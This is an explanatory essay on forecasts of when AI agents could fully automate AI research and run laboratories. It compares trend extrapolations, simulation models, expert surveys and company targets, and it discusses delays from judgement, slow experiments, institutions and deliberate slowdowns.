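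To run a laboratory on its own, an AI system would have to plan experiments and analyse their results. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on this kind of work, which can improve as soon as a new model is released. Full autonomy would also require buying robots, connecting instruments and getting permission to leave hazardous chemicals unattended, which are more like the changes that people have expected too soon. A forecast that gives one date for full autonomy could be too late for planning and analysis and too early for the equipment and permissions.

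## How do forecasters arrive at dates, and what dates do they give now?

Most dated forecasts cover desk work, and very few cover robots or self-running laboratories. The dates range from 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research, to 2116, the median date that AI researchers gave in a large survey for automating every human occupation. They differ partly because forecasters choose different milestones and partly because they use different methods. Forecasters extend a trend until it crosses a threshold, simulate the process behind the trend, or ask people what they expect.

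### Extending the time-horizon trend

If agents have a time horizon of h today, a milestone requires a horizon of H, and horizons double every D days, the wait in days is

D × log₂(H / h)

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) refitted METR's data in October and found that 50% horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. The leading model in the data, from April 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 645 times as long, or 9.3 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a working year in about 3.3 years, in mid-2029.

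Nobody knows whether a working year is the right threshold for an Automated Coder. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, required an 80% horizon of three years, but he wondered in the AI Futures Project's post that month whether a horizon of one month might be enough or 100 years might be needed. He cut his requirement to one year the following April because Claude Opus 4.6 had so impressed him.

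The doubling time is also uncertain. METR's figure for models since 2024 is 89 days. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from models' results instead of timing people, puts it at about six months. The table shows the date for each combination, counting from April 2026 and assuming that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons.

| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 89 days | Every 129 days | Every 6 months |
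|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Late 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| One working year | Mid 2028 | Mid 2029 | Late 2030 |
| Three working years | Late 2028 | Early 2030 | Late 2031 |
| 100 working years | Early 2030 | Late 2031 | Early 2034 |

Errors in today's horizon matter less than these choices. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by only five months at 129 days per doubling. Starting from real work instead of benchmarks moves the date further. Naam found a 33-fold gap between the two at OpenAI, which is five doublings, or 1.8 years at the same rate.

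All these dates assume that each doubling takes as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite. If the first doubling takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches one working year in mid-2028 and 100 working years in early 2029, and becomes infinite before the end of 2029. The date then depends little on which threshold is chosen but heavily on the 10%, which is very hard to measure.

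With Kokotajlo's other assumptions from December 2025 unchanged, switching to a plain exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought the date forward to 2030. Kokotajlo didn't take the recent speed-up as proof of a superexponential curve, because other benchmarks had sped up too. Companies had also begun to expand reinforcement learning very quickly in 2024, and could not keep that up once it used most of their training compute.

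### Extending the uplift trend

Kokotajlo also feared that by 2027 the cost of long tasks would have more or less made METR give up measuring time horizons. By August the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It is easier to guess what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would need.

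An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method extends the excess over 1. If the uplift is u today and U at the milestone, and the excess doubles every D months, the wait in months is

D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months, which gives a date of roughly May 2028. The table changes one of these estimates at a time.

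| Assumption changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |

The threshold of 32 comes from the project's full model. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because AI systems can complete coding tasks even when they work less efficiently than people. The change makes little difference, since going from 20 to 32 takes less than one doubling.

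The present uplift matters more, and the evidence about it conflicts. METR's trial in late 2025 gave figures between 1.04 and about 1.2, which METR considers too low, while Anthropic's staff reported 4 in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, so the figure for coding alone was presumably higher. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement that falls between these estimates.

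The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore doubled about every two months. Correcting for Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate the excess by the same factor.

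By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a 12-fold uplift. If they meant the same thing as in April, the excess had doubled every 3.7 months since then, close to the corrected figure. If the 12-fold report is also taken literally, less than one doubling remained before the threshold of 20, and the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2027. A forecaster who distrusts self-reports can accept the growth rate and still expect the Automated Coder one or two years later than that.

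### Other trends

Forecasters can also extrapolate from revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method extends that relationship to a guess at the revenue a company might have when it builds an Automated Coder. A cruder version, from December 2025, took revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year and extended it to $100 trillion, most of the world economy, which gave a date of the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project admits that earlier fast-growing technology industries all levelled off eventually.

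Forecasters can also compare actual progress with an earlier scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the pace estimated in August, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. But the same person had guessed the inputs to all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

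An older method starts from the human brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated how much computing the brain does and predicted that computers would match it in 2010. He later revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning, and each expected human-level AI in the late 2020s. In 2020 Cotra estimated the computing needed to train something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms and got a median date of 2050. Davidson's later model added AI's own contribution to research and originally gave 2040. With newer data on computing and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

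### The AI Futures Model

Extending a trend line ignores what causes the trend. Growth could slow when companies run short of chips, money or staff, and could speed up as AI does more of the research. The AI Futures Model simulates both effects in three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder. In the second, AI improves at research taste until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI research no longer needs people, and the model calculates how fast AI systems improve themselves.

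Forecasters run the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs, which gives a spread of dates, and then adjust the spread by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. In August Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60%.

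The table shows how the two longest-serving authors changed their medians for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added |

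The December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's *AI 2027* model had. Most of that change came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. The older model did not account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out, and a bug exaggerated AI's early contribution. Small changes in the inputs also move the dates. According to the AI Futures Project, raising Kokotajlo's doubling time for horizons from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved the April date from June to October 2028.

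The forecasts also have very wide ranges around their medians. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### The move to 2027

On 10 November the project's forecasts jumped again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

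All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody, including governments and companies, deliberately slows development by much, although the authors want a pause.

They used six methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

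| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far its research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | 2027, if software progress alone can keep accelerating |
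| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the existing model and keeps only the simulations in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs is only three months after the forecast. The median is later if the runs must also show a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this rules out many runs with faster growth.

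The agreement of six methods on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data, and an error there would affect several at once. METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were 1.3 instead of 2. The filtered model also relies on runs that its authors considered very unlikely three months earlier. If something missing from the model caused the acceleration, those runs match the 1.7 for the wrong reasons and may be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but could not reach a firm conclusion.

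Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The forecast for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI is less reliable than the one for AI research. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings provide no evidence about that conversion.

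### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. Thomas Kwa found that changing just one of them, how superexponential the growth in time horizon is, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, Kwa offered a model that has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizon.

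Let f be the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so human labour L has the effect of L / (1 − f). At 50% automation each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets 100 times as much. Software efficiency S then grows at the rate

dS/dt = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder. A second equation gives the level of automation:

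ln[f / (1 − f)] = v × ln(CS / E)

Here CS is effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency), and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Automation rises faster with capability when v is larger.

A simplified calculation shows why the model gives dates in the early 2030s. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the left side of the second equation from 0 to 4.6. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, that requires effective compute to grow almost 500,000-fold. Kwa assumes that software improves fivefold a year at the start and computing power grows 2.6-fold. Together they multiply effective compute 13-fold a year, so going from 50% to 99% takes about five years. The full model starts below 50% in most runs and slows the growth of computing power after 2029, and its median date is 2032.

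To be cautious, Kwa assumed that AI never automates the last few tasks, that extra work on automated tasks can't replace work on the tasks humans still do, and that capabilities don't grow superexponentially. The date is most sensitive to v and β, but even a β of 0.9, near the top of the range, gives 2034. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact year. Kwa is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone slows it down.

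Kwa's forecast predates METR's work at Anthropic by several months. It assumed that AI was speeding up research labour by a factor of 1.33 to 2 in January 2026, so a higher estimate today would bring the date forward. But Kwa's cautious assumptions would probably still give a later date than the November forecasts.

### Surveys and prediction platforms

Large surveys of AI researchers produce much later dates. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines outperform people at every task, was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation, was 2116. According to Sarma and colleagues, these dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

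The two dates are oddly far apart, because a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Respondents may have been thinking about actual adoption when the question mentioned occupations. The wording of a question about a single milestone can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, people give different dates when asked how likely a milestone is by a certain year than when asked for the year in which it becomes 50% likely. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most respondents had not thought much about the question.

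In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called this the most recent large survey of experts, although its answers predate coding agents and reasoning models. The dates also depend on who is asked. The 421 people in the 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for a similar milestone, but many of them were starting careers in AI, a field that may attract people who expect rapid progress.

Prediction platforms, where people revise their forecasts as news arrives, are closer to the second group. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. That forecast is a year old and predates METR's assessment, so the date may well be earlier now.

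### Company targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company may choose an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors, so a target is not a median forecast. But OpenAI said in September that it had met its earlier goal of an "automated research intern", although it was judging its own work.

Todd's rule is that six months in a company leader's forecast usually means six to 18 months. Under this rule, the 18 months from September 2026 to March 2028 become 18 to 54 months, which gives a date between March 2028 and March 2031. But the rule comes from short forecasts and may not hold over several years.

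Anthropic's official forecast of Nobel-level AI systems, by late 2026 or early 2027, was earlier still.

### Dates for robots and laboratories

The AI Futures Model does not simulate factories, robots or the automation of chip-making, so Lifland and Halstead adjust its results manually to account for them. In three-quarters of the model's runs, Halstead caps the time from an Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI at ten, five or two years, partly because automated hardware research and production could speed up progress.

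The scenario *AI 2027* does include robots. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes an "industrial explosion" in 2028, in which AI systems build robots that build more robots, after an explosion in software ability during 2027. The gap of about a year is part of a story, and neither the horizon trend nor the uplift trend supports it. Lifland also says the authors changed the scenario's dates little after finishing their forecasting work, because moving them would have meant a lot of rewriting.

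Playground projects that existing robots will complete nine in ten RoboDojo-RC tasks by late 2027 if the recent pace continues. Sarma and colleagues report that on prediction platforms, even forecasts for AGI questions that require robotics have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. An AI system would need some physical skill to meet the criteria of such a question, but not necessarily the ability to run a laboratory for weeks.

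The closest thing to a date for automated laboratories is the Nobel Turing Challenge's goal of developing, by 2050, AI systems that can automate discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. King, who says such systems must be able to control physical laboratories, writes that "progress is ahead of schedule" but doesn't offer an earlier date. King builds robot scientists and could be expected to be optimistic about them.

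The table collects the forecasts. Ranges for the Automated Coder run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Made | Median or target | Range or probability | Physical action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2027 – April 2030 | No |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | August 2026 | January 2029 | January 2027 – January 2050 | No |
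| Automated Coder | Lifland | August 2026 | January 2030 | June 2027 – October 2070 | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 2027 | Likely in 2027 | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | After 2027 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 | No |
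| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | September 2026 | March 2028 (target) | None given | No |
| 99% of AI research automated | METR | February 2026 | 2032 | Mostly early to mid-2030s | No |
| Superintelligence | Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 | None given | Unclear |
| AGI | Metaculus and Manifold | December 2025 | 2030 | None given | In some questions |
| Machines better at every task | 421 survey respondents | 2025 | 2030 | None given | Yes |
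| Machines better at every task | Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | 2047 | Wording can shift it 10–15 years | Yes |
| Every occupation automatable | Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | 2116 | None given | Yes |
| Nine in ten RoboDojo-RC tasks | Playground | Late 2026 | Late 2027, at the recent pace | One in four tasks at the slower pace | Yes |
| Robots building robots | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 2028 (scenario) | None given | Yes |
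| Nobel-quality discoveries | Nobel Turing Challenge | Standing goal | 2050 (goal) | "Ahead of schedule", according to King | Yes, in experimental fields |

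## What could make full agency arrive later than the trends suggest?

Forecasts that give dates before 2030 mostly extend trends in software and AI research. An agent running a laboratory for a month would also need good judgement, time for cells to grow, and permission to work unattended, and each of these could add years. Some delays affect what AI systems can do, while others affect only what people let them do. If an agent could run a chemistry laboratory by 2029 but no insurer would cover it until 2033, only its use would be delayed.

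### Why easily checked tasks improve fastest

Many sceptics argue that AI is improving quickly only at verifiable tasks, whose results anyone can check quickly, cheaply and accurately. Full agency also requires work that can't be checked this way, such as choosing a research question. If the sceptics are right, rapid progress in coding and mathematics is weak evidence about when agents will be able to direct research.

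Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it works best on tasks where success can be checked. A program that tests a piece of code in ten seconds can score 8,640 attempts a day on one computer. A research direction might take six months to prove good or bad, so a team trying one at a time would get two results a year. Those results would also be hard to interpret, since a good direction can fail through bad luck.

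Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that easy checking makes training easier and also lets an agent correct itself during a job. The agent can write tests, run them, fix whatever failed and repeat, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. On some tasks, a developer can score the agent's work for training, but the agent can't check it as it goes. Greenblatt thinks agents do much worse on these tasks, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

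In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected it to be four times. Greenblatt forecast that the 50% horizon on these easily checked tasks would reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon would still be only hours or days.

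Greenblatt's own trials suggest that agents' progress depends on how much a task needs new ideas, as well as on how easily the work can be checked. On two software projects that would take a person years, agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, they made between a few days and just over a week of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and at deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

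METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, so a design can presumably clear METR's bar without being good enough to use.

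METR (2026) found in June that Claude Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model it had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) judged the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

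### Is judgement stuck, or a couple of years behind?

Todd (2026) replies in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that sceptics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving quickly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and gives examples from philosophy, research, law and writing.

The philosophy example is a benchmark called LMCA, which contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the benchmark compares their scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. METR (2026) also used LMCA to test Opus 5.5, so Todd and the sceptics may be drawing on much the same results. The sceptics emphasise that models are still below people, while Todd emphasises how quickly they are catching up.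 LMCA does not test whether a model can produce a good argument, which may be harder than scoring one.

Todd cites a benchmark for research taste in which a model designs experiments to improve a given outcome, such as how well another model does a particular task. A model with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same result. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. But the benchmark supplies the goal and the metric, and good taste in science also includes deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

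In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. Todd adds that spending on legal AI roughly tripled in 2026, and that books with more than a quarter of their text generated by AI earn about 10% of book revenue. The spending and revenue figures are good evidence that people will pay for the work, but weaker evidence of the AI's judgement, because a lawyer or writer may have set the direction and thrown away the bad drafts.

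All such evidence comes from tasks that are at least partly checkable, because measuring progress on a task requires some way of scoring it. For the same reason, sceptics can't measure a lack of progress on the other tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Todd also argues that the progress should continue. How easily a task can be checked is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and some of what a model learns on easy-to-check tasks carries over. Greenblatt is less optimistic about this carry-over, and thinks taste in one field doesn't currently transfer well to others and comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge body of data. Pretraining may be improving two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

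How fast AI judgement improves matters more than how far it now lags behind coding. Suppose coding agents will be good enough for an unattended laboratory in two years, and judgement is now where coding was two years ago. At coding's pace, judgement would be good enough in four years, at the end of 2030. At half that pace it would take until the end of 2034, and at a third, until the end of 2038. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

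Todd's evidence makes it hard to believe that judgement has stopped improving, but it does not show that the lag is only two years. Todd expects AI to be superhuman at many of these tasks after four more years of present trends, though it could take as little as one year if AI discovers a more efficient way to learn. Greenblatt's median forecast for AI research is that by early 2031, a leading AI company would be better off losing all its human researchers and programmers than going back to the AI of 2020. That forecast dates from spring 2026, so it doesn't reflect METR's work at Anthropic.

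A shortage of judgement would delay the capability itself, and people can't use an ability that doesn't exist yet.

### When the experiment takes longer than the thinking

Even an agent with excellent judgement would have to wait for the results of its experiments. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), Zitnik and colleagues compare biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can check a candidate solution at almost no cost. AI systems have made progress on old mathematical problems by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. Biomedical tests are slow and costly, and each gives only partial, noisy information, so an agent has little feedback to learn from.

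Suppose a biologist spends two weeks planning an experiment and analysing its results, and the cell culture itself takes another two weeks. If P is the time spent thinking, E the time taken by the experiment and s the factor by which AI speeds up the thinking, the overall gain is

(P + E) / (P/s + E)

If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes about three and a half hours instead of two weeks. The whole round then takes 14.14 days instead of 28, so research goes only 1.98 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of research. Scarce computing time may set the same kind of limit on AI research. The table shows how the speedup depends on the time a person spends thinking.

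| Thinking time per round | Whole round before | Whole round after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 16 days | 14.02 days | 1.14 times |
| 2 weeks | 28 days | 14.14 days | 1.98 times |
| 6 weeks | 56 days | 14.42 days | 3.88 times |

A laboratory can save time by running experiments in parallel, as long as none depends on another's result. Growing 96 cultures on one plate takes no longer than growing a single culture. GPT-5 tested tens of thousands of mixtures at Ginkgo in six rounds.

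Parallel work helps less when each experiment depends on the one before. Ten rounds of two-week cultures take at least 20 weeks, however many plates the laboratory has. If each culture has two possible outcomes, an agent could save time by starting both follow-ups alongside the first culture. It would then complete two rounds every two weeks with three cultures, and all ten rounds in about ten weeks with 15. Doing all ten rounds at once would take two weeks and 1,023 cultures. But this works only if the agent can foresee the possible outcomes, and unforeseen results are often the most important. It also requires that the later cultures don't need cells grown in the earlier ones.

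Choosing better experiments reduces the number of rounds needed. *AIMBio-Mat* (2026), a proposed platform for discovering materials, would recommend the experiment whose result is likely to be most useful, much as Óptima did when it improved a reaction. It would exclude unsafe or forbidden experiments.

Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest toxic dose out of 15, and each round of testing takes two weeks. Testing upwards from the smallest dose could take 15 rounds, or 30 weeks. Starting with the middle dose and halving the range each time takes four rounds, or eight weeks. But good biologists already do this, so AI would save them less time, and noisy results would mean repeating some tests.

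Simulation could remove some of the waiting, but a simulator is only as reliable as the experiments used to build and check it. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a problem that laboratory testing revealed. AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target, and tests against several targets showed that many bound to the wrong ones. The agents worked out why from the raw sequencing data and switched to other families of shapes. Even so, the paper calls laboratory testing the main bottleneck in biological discovery.

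Slow experiments mostly delay discoveries, not full agency. Human biologists also wait two weeks for their cells, and an agent that waited and then carried on sensibly would be just as autonomous as they are. Full agency would arrive later only if developers needed many slow experiments to train agents for it.

Slow experiments can also delay use, because they make it take longer to show that an agent is reliable. To be 95% confident that an agent completes at least 95% of its month-long projects, a laboratory would need to see it complete 59 in a row. One laboratory running one project at a time would need nearly five years, while 20 laboratories sharing the work could do it in three months.

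Forecasters who give dates for physical work put it later than AI research. Greenblatt gives a median of late 2034 for AI that contributes more than people across a group of activities including mining, manufacturing and biotechnology research, almost four years after the median for AI research. Ajeya Cotra's medians for similar milestones are early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production. Greenblatt warns that the gap between medians exaggerates the typical wait, because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time.

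### Will organisations change more slowly than AI?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the technology will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

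Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program from the health-records company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases.

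A laboratory would face similar questions before letting an agent handle solvents overnight. If the agent caused a fire, the laboratory, the robot's manufacturer and the AI company might each blame the others. Until a court or a contract settled who would pay, an insurer could reasonably insist that a person stay in the building, even if the agent made fewer mistakes than the staff.

The best answer to this argument is that AI capabilities can advance before hospitals, universities or insurers are ready. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, and Cotra concludes that AI is already speeding up AI research dramatically at Anthropic. A company with its own building and a willing insurer could also develop a laboratory agent while every university still banned it. If the agent succeeded, other laboratories would have evidence that it was safe, and competitors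 would have a reason to hurry.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* offers a weaker answer, suggesting that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for the essay's popularity doesn't affect how long a clinical trial takes.

Kapoor and colleagues could accept most of the better answer, since they don't expect capabilities to stall. They also allow that institutions could change, and ask whether drug testing could be faster, for instance through more computer simulation. Their argument is therefore mainly about use, and it is convincing for hospitals and for laboratories that handle dangerous materials. Limits on use could also delay physical capability somewhat, because developers can't learn from month-long unattended experiments until somebody allows them.

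### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies could also decide to slow AI down. Mowshowitz, who thinks very rapid progress would probably end badly, stresses that AI companies could choose to stop or others could stop them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself.

A slowdown can limit either how AI models are used or how capable they become. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The order blocked use of the models but did not reduce their capability, and Anthropic had released a newer version of Fable by November.

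Limits on training or research would delay full agency, but a pause might delay it by less than the pause's own length. In Thomas Kwa's model, effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, with growth in computing power contributing a factor of 2.6. If a worldwide pause stopped all AI research for a year while factories kept making chips at the same rate, companies would end the pause with 2.6 times as much computing power. That increase is worth about 37% of a normal year's progress on a logarithmic scale, so if companies could use all of it at once, the pause would delay AI by about seven and a half months. A pause by one company would do less, because it could not delay the most advanced AI by more than that company's lead over its nearest competitor.

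Forecasts based on trends mostly leave out choices that could slow AI. Greenblatt says the dates in the spring forecast mostly ignore aggressive government action to slow AI, and that this may be a mistake.
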